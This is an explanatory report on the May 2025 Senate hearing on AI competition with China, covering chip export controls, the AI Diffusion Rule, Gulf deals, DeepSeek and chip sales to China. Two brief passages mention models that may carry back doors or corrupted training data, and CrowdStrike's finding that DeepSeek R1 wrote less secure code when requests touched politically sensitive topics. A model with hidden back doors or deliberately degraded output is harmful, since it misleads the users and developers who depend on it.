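# The May 2025 Senate hearing "Winning the AI Race": chips, export controls and light regulation

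## The hearing and the AI Diffusion Rule

On 8 May 2025 the United States Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing on competition with China in artificial intelligence (AI), titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Four company executives testified: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Michael Intrator of CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Together they argued that the United States wins this competition if the rest of the world builds on American AI technology, and that it should therefore loosen its export rules for third countries and regulate AI lightly at home.

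Advanced AI runs on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Developers use them to build models from data (training) and to run the finished models for users (inference). American companies design the leading chips, and the US government restricts who may buy them through export controls. These are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to other countries, usually enforced by requiring a license. From October 2022 the chip controls mainly targeted China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the license requirement to the whole world with a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. "Diffusion" means the spread and adoption of a technology, and at the hearing it mostly meant the adoption of American AI abroad.

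### The witnesses and their companies

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the hearing as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the purpose was to examine how removing regulatory barriers along the AI supply chain could speed up innovation. Cruz's broader argument, that Europe had regulated its technology industry into decline, recurred throughout the session. The hearing ran from 10:02 a.m. to 1:13 p.m. with 22 senators present, according to the committee's printed record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

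Smith brought a chart of what the industry calls the AI stack, the layers on which an AI service is built. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which includes land, electricity, chips and data centers. AI models make up most of the middle layer, and applications such as ChatGPT sit on top. AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, belong to the infrastructure layer. CoreWeave began by mining cryptocurrency in a garage and by the end of 2024 had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers. OpenAI builds models and sells ChatGPT, which according to Altman had more than 500 million users a week. It was also moving into infrastructure through Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan announced with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft works at all three layers. It was spending more than $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year, and it sells Copilot, an AI assistant,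 as an application.

These companies are also each other's customers and suppliers. CoreWeave had a contract worth nearly $12 billion to provide OpenAI with computing capacity. Microsoft builds most of its Copilot products on OpenAI's models, and the two companies run a joint board that decides whether a model is safe to deploy. Su described close partnerships between AMD and both Microsoft and OpenAI. Smith told the Senate Commerce Committee that Microsoft works with the other three companies, and that each company's success depends on that of the others.

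No critic of the industry, independent researcher or former official testified. This matters most for the testimony on exports, because the witnesses had business abroad to gain or lose. AMD sells chips worldwide, Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, and OpenAI had just begun to offer foreign governments help with data centers in return for investment in Stargate. Altman admitted to "talking my book a little bit" when he argued that America should aim to win on products. These interests don't make the companies' argument wrong, but any challenge to it had to come from senators, who each had about five minutes and many other subjects to cover. Nvidia, whose chips CoreWeave uses, did not testify either, although Cruz cited its view that American chips should go everywhere, even to China.

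Senators repeatedly raised electricity and data center permits. Intrator cited a government estimate that data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Smith said Microsoft's main permitting problem in the United States was the federal wetlands permit, administered by the Army Corps of Engineers, which often takes 18 to 24 months. The company typically gets its state and local permits in six to nine. Microsoft also estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians over a decade. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania worried about household power bills, and Smith answered that Microsoft pays for grid improvements so that its neighbors do not have to. Gary Peters of Michigan recalled Altman telling him that AI could eliminate upwards of 70 percent of jobs, and Altman replied that what is new this time is how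 fast the change could happen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii pressed Smith on copyright and on whether AI companies want to pay as little as possible for the human work used to train their models. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota raised deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Altman thought nobody could stop others from generating them now that capable models circulate freely. Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked about children, and Altman agreed that they need much stronger protection than adults.

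### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, put the rule into effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) starts by requiring a license for every advanced AI chip going to any buyer in any country. It then sets exceptions and limits based on the country, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer accepts.

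BIS measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The license requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some less powerful chips with high performance relative to their area.

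The rule sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and the witnesses called tiers. Tier One consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use there without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. One condition barred them from renting outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced kind of model. Tier Three was made up of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. BIS kept its strict controls on these countries and its presumption that it would refuse a license. Tier Two covered all other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi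 Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS also looked at where a buyer's ultimate parent company was based, so a Chinese firm could not get around the controls by opening a subsidiary in Germany.

Most of the new machinery concerned Tier Two. Small orders needed no license: each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, provided that it certified its running total and the chips did not pass through a distributor. For larger orders BIS would grant licenses up to a national cap of 790 million TPP, cumulative over the years 2025 to 2027. Dividing the cap by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

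790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

The same figure appears in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet issued with the rule. A government could double its national cap by giving the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips. CoreWeave alone was running five times as many GPUs as the basic cap allowed a whole country, though that count is not adjusted for older and weaker chips.

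A Tier Two country could obtain chips beyond its cap. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and data center operators could get around it by applying for "validated end user" status, which required them to meet security standards and pass a review by several government agencies. A company based outside Tier Three could seek national validated end user status, which gave it a separate allowance in each country. The allowance grew every quarter until 2027, and several such companies could operate in the same country.

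| Limit in Tier Two countries | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

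Companies based in Tier One, such as Microsoft, could instead apply for universal status, which let them build data centers anywhere outside Tier Three under a single authorization. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total computing power outside Tier One, and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier Two country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 in Tier Two and 70,000 in any one Tier Two country.

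BIS also added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and a thief can quickly copy them and send them anywhere. Exporters therefore needed a license or an exception to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. Ordinary use of a model over the internet was also exempt, so a customer in India could go on using ChatGPT, because BIS was regulating where the weights and large groups of chips were physically located.

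Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. BIS intended the delay to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. Some security requirements for validated end users would not start until January 2026.

### Why the Biden administration wrote it

BIS gave security reasons first. It expected more capable models to help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons, and to support powerful cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance. The earlier controls had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China, but Chinese companies had bought them through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. A worldwide license requirement would let the government see where the chips went and attach conditions to sales.

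Large quantities of chips posed a separate problem because training the most advanced models takes very large clusters. Limiting the size of clusters abroad therefore limits who can train such models. BIS set the allowances for national validated end users to stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the leading models would need. During that year, the government and developers could study the risks of each new generation and prepare safeguards before the ability to build it spread. This reasoning depends on a forecast that the best models would keep requiring the largest clusters. BIS based the forecast on a decade in which leading developers had increased their computing power by many orders of magnitude, and on their plans for clusters many times larger.

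The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and it argued that the rule would help American technology spread by speeding up small orders and giving trusted operators a clear path. BIS accepted that the full benefits of AI would not arrive unless trusted buyers abroad could get chips in large numbers, and that American developers might need big data centers overseas. The administration and the four witnesses largely agreed on the goal of spreading American technology, but they disagreed about whether the United States could cap its sales to most countries and still have those countries build on its technology.

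### The rule on the morning of the hearing

By 8 May the rule had few defenders in Washington. Cruz told the Senate Commerce Committee that he and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington State, had together urged the Biden administration not to adopt it, and that President Trump had now confirmed his plan to rescind it. BIS later told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. At the time of the hearing, the compliance date was still a week away, so nobody there could point to a record of how the caps had affected sales, smuggling or foreign buyers' choices. Smith said Microsoft's customers in Tier Two countries already feared losing access to American technology, but their fear is not evidence of lost business.

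Cruz and Cantwell had both opposed the rule, but they did not want quite the same replacement. Cruz called the rule overly complex and unfair to trading partners. Cantwell also wanted American chips sold very widely, but on terms set by the United States, which would require buyers' governments to prevent chips from reaching China, let the United States verify this, and open their markets to American cloud companies. She also objects to using export controls as leverage in trade talks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, her office's account of the day.

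With the rule on its way out, Cruz asked each witness near the end of the session what should replace it, noting that ending the rule did not have to mean ending all restrictions. None of the four asked for unrestricted sales. Altman accepted "some constraints" and said that OpenAI intended to keep its largest data centers and its training in the United States while building inference centers with partners abroad. Su wanted simpler rules. Intrator put national security first but complained that the industry had had too little say in the old rule. Smith made the most specific proposal, which was to drop the caps on Tier Two but keep the security standards for the data centers that receive the chips.

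## The argument for exporting American AI to third countries

Smith's proposal to drop the caps rested on an argument that the four witnesses made in pieces over three hours. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that the contest with China will depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. By his figures, 18 percent of people live in China and 4 percent in the United States, which leaves 78 percent elsewhere. Put in order, the argument has four premises:

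1. Smith argued that technology markets have network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The first supplier to establish itself in a country is therefore hard to displace.
2. Su and Intrator argued that foreign buyers who can't get American chips will take whatever else is available, even if it is worse.
3. Su argued that adoption improves the product. More users attract more developers, whose work makes the technology better and widens the American lead.
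4. Altman argued that the layers of the AI stack spread together, because companies will increasingly design chips, models and applications as one system.

If all four premises are true, a cap harms the United States much more than the lost sales alone would, because China gains a market that it will keep and American technology improves more slowly. The argument depends most on the second premise. If capped buyers cannot get chips elsewhere, they buy fewer and wait, and no Chinese supplier takes the market first.

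### Network effects and the Huawei precedent

Smith took his main evidence from telecommunications. Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early equipment and defined the international standards, according to his prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee. Then the Chinese company Huawei invested in its own products, China's government subsidized their sale, and many developing countries built their networks on them. By 2020 the first Trump administration was dealing with the security risks of Huawei's 5G equipment. Smith saw early signs that China wanted to do the same in AI by offering developing countries subsidized chips and promising to build them data centers. Cantwell feared "another Huawei", in which the United States would fall behind and then have to ask other countries to remove equipment they had already installed.

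This history supports the first premise less well than Smith suggested. By his own account, the Western companies were first, and Huawei overtook them with the help of subsidies. The case does support a narrower claim, that replacing a network a country has already built is slow and expensive. It also suggests that cheap finance matters at least as much as speed. Smith seemed to accept this when he told Cruz that the United States needs the financial means to reach African countries where Huawei has done well.

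The witnesses' written answers after the hearing weaken the premise further. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked Altman and Smith about lock-in, the risk that a hospital or bank gets stuck with an AI supplier that has fallen behind. Altman replied that firms typically use several models from several developers. Smith called the AI ecosystem open and "increasingly decentralized", and said Microsoft's cloud customers can choose among models from many companies and run them on other clouds. If customers can switch that easily, a country that starts with Chinese AI can switch too. These answers are compatible with the argument for exports only if lock-in is weak between models but strong for chips and data centers. That is plausible, since a data center is a large investment and developers adapt their software to particular chips, but neither man made the distinction.

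Andy Kim of New Jersey tested the fourth premise by asking Altman whether a country that builds on American infrastructure is then likely to use American applications. Altman said it probably makes this "marginally more likely". He then gave a different reason for wanting the whole stack abroad to be American, which was that nobody can be sure what back doors or corrupted data a model might contain if its developers trained it on a stack they don't trust. This security argument may be a good one, but it does not show that exporting chips leads more people to use American applications such as ChatGPT. Most countries had little AI infrastructure of their own at the time, yet ChatGPT was already, according to Altman, the most widely adopted AI service in the world, which suggests that the link is weak.

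The third premise has a similar gap. Su described a cycle in which adoption brings in developers, and Altman said that real users relying on a product for their hardest tasks give its maker an advantage that good chips and good models alone do not. Both effects are familiar from earlier software. But the diffusion rule capped chip shipments and left foreign customers free to use American models over the internet. Altman told Jerry Moran of Kansas that ChatGPT works well even on poor connections, because the heavy processing happens in the cloud and only a little text has to travel. He was talking about rural America, but the same holds for a user in Jakarta. OpenAI could therefore keep learning from foreign users under the caps, as long as it had enough computing power somewhere. AMD had more to lose, because foreign developers need AMD chips to build software for them.

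### Whether China could supply the chips

Huawei could make telecom equipment in volume, but not AI chips, because American controls had cut Chinese companies off from the most advanced chip factories and much of the equipment used in them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He expected most or all of them to go to companies in China.

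Under the caps, a Tier Two country's basic allowance was about 50,000 H100s, and an Ascend chip is weaker than an H100. By that estimate of Huawei's output, everything it made in 2025 would have matched the allowances of at most four countries, while Smith counted 120 nations in Tier Two. Other estimates were higher. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Even if Huawei had exported all of these, they would have covered about a dozen allowances, and Chinese AI companies were themselves short of chips.

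Huawei looked for customers abroad, but on a small scale. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. Three thousand chips is less than twice the number that the diffusion rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a license.

So in 2025 and 2026 a capped country could not have replaced its missing American chips with Chinese ones. This weakens Intrator's version of the premise more than Su's. Intrator said that nature abhors a vacuum and that buyers will accept something suboptimal over nothing, which assumes that a supplier is ready to step in. Su conceded in her written statement that the alternatives were less advanced, but warned that they would "mature over time". On this view the danger lay in the late 2020s, after the caps were due to end. Smith was also looking further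 ahead when he asked, in reply to Kim, how a government could bet on American suppliers for critical infrastructure if it was not confident that they could meet its needs. A country choosing a partner for ten or twenty years might well turn away from the United States because of a three-year cap, even with no Chinese chips on offer yet. No witness named a government that had done so.

Some plans would have run into the caps quickly. Intrator's statement mentions a European Union program to build five "gigafactories", very large computing centers with roughly 100,000 advanced chips each. EU members such as Poland and Greece were in Tier Two, so one gigafactory in Poland would have needed twice the basic national allowance. The operator could have applied for validated end user status instead. The harm from the caps would therefore have depended on how fast BIS approved such applications, and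 the rule did not run long enough to show how fast that would be.

### Computing power moving abroad

BIS wanted the caps to keep chips from China and also to prevent the largest clusters from moving to countries with cheap energy and rich state investors, where the United States would have less control over who trained advanced models and how well they guarded the weights. This is why even trusted American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Anthropic, a developer that competes with OpenAI, publicly supported the rule in April 2025 as a way to protect the American lead in computing power. It also asked BIS to tighten the exemption for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit.

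Altman came closest to answering this concern, with his plan to keep OpenAI's training in the United States and put only inference centers abroad. Smith said in his statement that more than half of Microsoft's infrastructure spending that fiscal year was going to the United States. Both companies were already doing roughly what BIS wanted, but they could change their business plans if a foreign government offered better terms, whereas the rule would have bound them.

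The line between training and inference is also less firm than Altman's answer implied. Large clusters of the same GPUs can do either job. Altman said in his prepared statement that OpenAI had found a way to make models more capable by using more computing power when they run, as well as during training. A large inference center abroad is therefore a source of advanced capability, and its owner needs the model's weights on site to run the model. Even under Altman's division of labor, the foreign centers would need security rules.

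### What should replace the rule

The four answers to Cruz's question about a replacement differed mostly in how specific they were. Altman wanted the government to think in terms of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", but the only guardrail he specified was keeping the most critical work at home. Su wanted simpler rules that would let allies use American technology while protecting it, and that would be stable enough to plan around. Intrator, who put national security first, argued in his written statement that controls should target specific technologies, buyers and countries, and account for the risk that other governments retaliate.

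Smith described a system in which the United States would allow exports of even its most advanced GPUs to any data center run by a trusted provider that met physical and cybersecurity standards. The provider would have to prevent diversion of the chips and ensure that the Chinese military was not using them remotely, wherever the data center was. It would also have to block certain uses, such as designing a biological or nuclear weapon. Most of this came from the Biden rule. In a written answer to Cantwell, Smith called the rule's security standards sensible but objected to its country tiers and numerical limits.

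Smith qualified that objection, opposing the limits "absent a universal license". The Biden rule's universal validated end user status came close to this for companies like Microsoft, but a cloud company based in India or the Emirates could not apply for it. The caps might even have helped Microsoft against local competitors, which makes its opposition somewhat more credible as a view about policy. But Microsoft's plans also depended on customers in those countries continuing to trust American suppliers.

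Cantwell used Malaysia to illustrate her own conditions, which were market access for American cloud companies and verified safeguards against diversion. She also proposed a "tech NATO" of five advanced democracies that would set common rules and tell other countries not to buy from suppliers with government back doors. Intrator agreed with the goal but doubted the group would be enough, because countries outside it would still want AI and would "proceed with what they can proceed with".

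All of these proposals replace an easily checked number with conditions that somebody has to verify. In her written answers to Schatz, Su said that AMD reviews every order for export compliance, screens its customers and uses sales records to learn about indirect buyers. She added that enforcement needs close cooperation between industry and government, and that the government must have the resources to monitor compliance. None of the witnesses estimated how many inspectors it would take to check data centers in a hundred countries. A cap has the advantage of limiting the damage when verification fails.

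### The companies' business in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates shows most clearly what the companies stood to gain. In his statement, Smith praised Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company, and a separate venture with the American investment firm BlackRock and the Emirati fund MGX that aimed to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Smith had joined G42's board. He named the Emirates, a Tier Two country where Microsoft was a major investor, among the "key American allies and partners" that he said the caps were driving away.

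OpenAI's interest was newer. Through a program called OpenAI for Countries, it offered partner countries help with data centers in return for investment in Stargate. Altman's statement described the program as building "a global, growing network effect for democratic AI". The program also gave OpenAI a way to finance its own data centers in the United States, which it could not do on the same scale if partner countries had no access to chips.

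Schatz asked Altman in writing why the Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, was a trustworthy partner. Altman replied that the country aimed to lead the world in bringing AI into industry and society, that it had planned for this for years, and that American companies should not "sit on the sidelines". This explains why the Emirates is an attractive customer, but on trust he said only that OpenAI was working with the US government to meet the highest security standards and that export controls should help align countries around free expression and safeguards against surveillance. Schatz also asked what the Emirates would have to do to make OpenAI reconsider. Altman named no specific act, but wrote that foreign partnerships will succeed only if they follow American security standards and that foreign governments must comply with OpenAI's usage policies. In effect he left the judgment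 about the Emirates to the US government while asking it to loosen its rules.

### Policy after the rescission

BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, five days after the hearing and two days before companies would have had to comply. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS justified this by saying the rule stifled innovation, was overly complex and harmed diplomatic relations. The law firm describes the rule as formally rescinded, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that BIS had only started the process and still had to publish a formal notice. BIS gave no date for the promised replacement and did not say what would be in it.

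Older controls stayed in force. Since 2023, exporters had needed licenses to send advanced chips to several dozen countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. India, Poland and Switzerland had not been on that list, so the rescission freed buyers there from both the caps and the license requirement. Exports to the Gulf returned to case-by-case licensing, which gave the administration wide discretion.

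BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One covered the use of advanced chips to train AI models, another covered how companies should guard against diversion, and the third was a warning about China's own advanced chips. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably made its Ascend chips in breach of American export controls, so anyone who dealt in them risked breaking the law too. Crowell & Moring read this as a ban on anyone, American or not, using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D. BIS's first press release said that using such chips anywhere in the world broke the rules, but within three days BIS replaced it with a version that described the risks of using them.

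This guidance bears on the second premise because a Malaysian or Saudi company that risks American penalties for using Huawei's chips has a strong reason to avoid them, however few Nvidia chips it can get. The administration was removing the limit on American supply while also discouraging use of the Chinese alternative. The threat of penalties works best on companies that need American technology for other purposes. It may also confirm the fear Smith described, that dependence on American suppliers leaves a country exposed to decisions in Washington.

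The first large agreements came the same week, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. On 13 May AMD and Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a plan to spend up to $10 billion on 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years. Two days later the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about fourteen times the power that all of CoreWeave's data centers were using at the end of 2024. On 22 May OpenAI said it would be a main user of the campus through Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that G42 would build.

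In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made exporting the full AI stack official policy and directed the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The design follows Altman's premise that the layers belong together, and the financing addresses the weakness Smith had identified in the competition with Huawei. Participants still need export licenses where the law requires them, so the program does not settle how many chips a country may have or on what terms.

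Licenses for the Gulf took longer than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each company's allotment exceeded the basic cap that the Biden rule had set for its whole country over three years. The department had kept the security conditions in Smith's proposal and dropped the fixed caps, but it still decided quantities one buyer at a time. Further purchases by the Emirates and Saudi Arabia therefore depended on new decisions in Washington, which was far from the simple and predictable rules that Su had asked for.

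## China's position and the sale of chips to it

While Washington was deciding how freely to supply the Gulf with chips, it also had to decide what to sell to China. That decision depends partly on how far ahead American companies are and how much of their lead comes from chips. At the hearing, Cruz asked each witness who was winning and how close China was.

### The size of the American lead

All four witnesses said the United States was ahead of China, but none put a number on the lead. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that American models were the best in the world, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Su, who spoke only about chips, said America was ahead but China was catching up because "you can get a lot done" without the best ones. Intrator thought the United States led in infrastructure but might lose that lead through slow permitting. Smith said the race was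 close and would probably stay close. Two senators gave estimates. Eric Schmitt of Missouri put China two to six months behind on language models and a couple of years behind on chips, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said the American lead had shrunk to about six months.

Lummis was near the best later estimate. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI calculated that since 2023 Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the best American ones, ranging from four to fourteen. The gap looks smaller in Stanford University's AI Index, which uses scores from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top American model scored 1.7 percent higher than the top Chinese model in February 2025 and 2.7 percent higher in March 2026. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because models that differ a lot on hard tasks get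 similar scores when people vote on everyday questions.

Neither measure shows how well Chinese developers would do without American models to learn from. Developers that are behind can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Epoch AI's comparison also leaves out models that companies in either country have not released.

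The gap in chips is wider. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated in December 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Su's point about doing without the best chips is still partly right. In 2025 Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips and outperforms Nvidia's leading 72-chip system of the time, while using about four times the electricity. China can probably supply the power, and Smith warned Dan Sullivan of Alaska never to underestimate how many power plants it can build. But this approach needs many chips, and Huawei can't yet make them in large numbers.

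### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Anyone could download R1, and it performed about as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors were reacting partly to the reported cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

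Cruz asked the witnesses whether DeepSeek had been a seismic event. Altman said it was "not a huge deal". He saw a good open model and an app that had briefly passed ChatGPT in downloads, and he would have worried only if the app had looked likely to become the default. Su placed DeepSeek "somewhere in between" and thought its openness had mattered most. Intrator called it "a starting gun" because it showed the public and financial markets that China was a formidable competitor. Smith agreed with Su and added that Microsoft had already been following DeepSeek as one of several promising Chinese startups.

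Su and Smith both said that constraints had pushed DeepSeek to find other methods. Smith's example, that it hired people no more than four years out of university, has nothing to do with chips. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives better evidence. The company trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American controls of October 2022. Those controls limited how fast chips could exchange data with each other, so the H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has less than half the bandwidth to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and scheduled the transfers to run during calculations, so that the chips spent little time waiting for data. They also designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each piece of text it processes.

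The constraint did shape V3's engineering, but it was weak because it barely reduced the H800's computing speed. BIS banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. V3 therefore shows that the first version of the controls was badly designed, but it provides little evidence about the stricter version that followed.

DeepSeek's staff have described the controls as a serious obstacle. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. That December, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. Efficiency doesn't close the gap with American developers, because they can copy published techniques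 and run them on far more hardware. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and supports export controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the industry's usual rate of improvement.

The export controls appear to delay Chinese models and reduce their number. They don't prevent a talented Chinese company from building a good model some months after American companies do. That is a failure if the controls were meant to stop China from building such models at all, but not if they were meant to preserve an American lead.

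### The DeepSeek app and the open model

Jacky Rosen of Nevada, who had introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, asked Smith how to treat models from adversarial countries. Smith distinguished DeepSeek's app from its model. Microsoft did not let its employees use the app and kept it out of its app store, because the app sends data to China and produces what Smith called propaganda. The model is a file that Microsoft can run on its own computers without sending data elsewhere. Smith said Microsoft had analyzed the model and changed its code to "remove the harmful side effects".

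This deals well with the data problem but only partly with the model's behavior. A model consists mostly of weights, which nobody can read like ordinary code. Microsoft trained R1 further so that it would answer questions it had been avoiding, but this method corrects only the faults that somebody has thought to test for. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws up to 50 percent more often when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that this was intentional.

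Ted Budd of North Carolina worried that application developers, particularly in poorer countries, would build on free Chinese models. Altman promised that OpenAI would release a leading open model that summer, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, against just under 16 percent for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open models handled about 13 percent of the text over roughly the same period, and almost 30 percent in some weeks. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions.

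China was gaining in open models by Smith's test of worldwide adoption, although downloads are a poor guide to daily use and far more people use ChatGPT than download models. China made these gains without exporting many chips. A company in Kenya can run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware in an American company's data center, so Altman's view that the whole AI stack spreads together was wrong about open models. Selling more American chips abroad would not by itself have won these users back, because they wanted cheap models they could modify.

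### The question of sales to China

Cruz came closest to asking what China should be allowed to buy. He contrasted Nvidia's view that American chips should go everywhere with the view that the United States should withhold at least the most advanced ones. The witnesses accepted restrictions in general, but their answers were about third countries. Smith mentioned the Chinese military but not sales to Chinese companies. Intrator went a little further, writing in an answer to Schatz that carefully designed controls would limit China's access to vital technology. No witness named a chip or performance level at which sales should stop.

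Su had the most at stake. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told AMD that it would need a license to sell its MI308 chip to China, and told Nvidia the same about its H20. Both companies had designed these chips to stay within the earlier limits. AMD expected a charge of up to about $800 million for inventory and orders it might be unable to use, and two days before the hearing it estimated that it would lose $1.5 billion in revenue in 2025. Su didn't mention the MI308 in her testimony, and no senator asked her about it. When Schatz asked in writing which Chinese use of AI most threatened the United States, she replied that AMD was "not in a position to identify or prioritize" such threats and would follow the regulations.

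Cantwell's objection to using export controls as leverage in trade talks applied to China too. "Export controls are not a trade strategy", she said. If the government restricts a chip because it is dangerous in Chinese hands, a concession on tariffs or minerals doesn't make the chip safer.

Sullivan asked Smith whether it was in the national interest for American venture capital to fund Chinese AI, citing a $75 million funding round led by the firm Benchmark. Smith recommended attracting the best people to the United States, where they would find investors. A Treasury rule already restricted some of these investments, and in December 2025 Congress wrote such limits into law in the annual defense bill.

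### From the H20 to the H200

The administration did what Cantwell had warned against. In July 2025 it said it would license sales of the H20 and MI308 after all, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a 2018 law forbids charging for export licenses.

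The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying. Regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, and the company denied there were any. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter that ended in October. AMD sold more, about $390 million worth of MI308 chips to China in the last three months of 2025.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. An exporter had to have the chips tested in the United States, show that the sales would not cause shortages at home, and ship China no more than half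 as much of a product as it sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The government collected its share by having the chips pass through the United States and charging a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Because a tariff applies to imports, the government avoided calling the payment an export tax.

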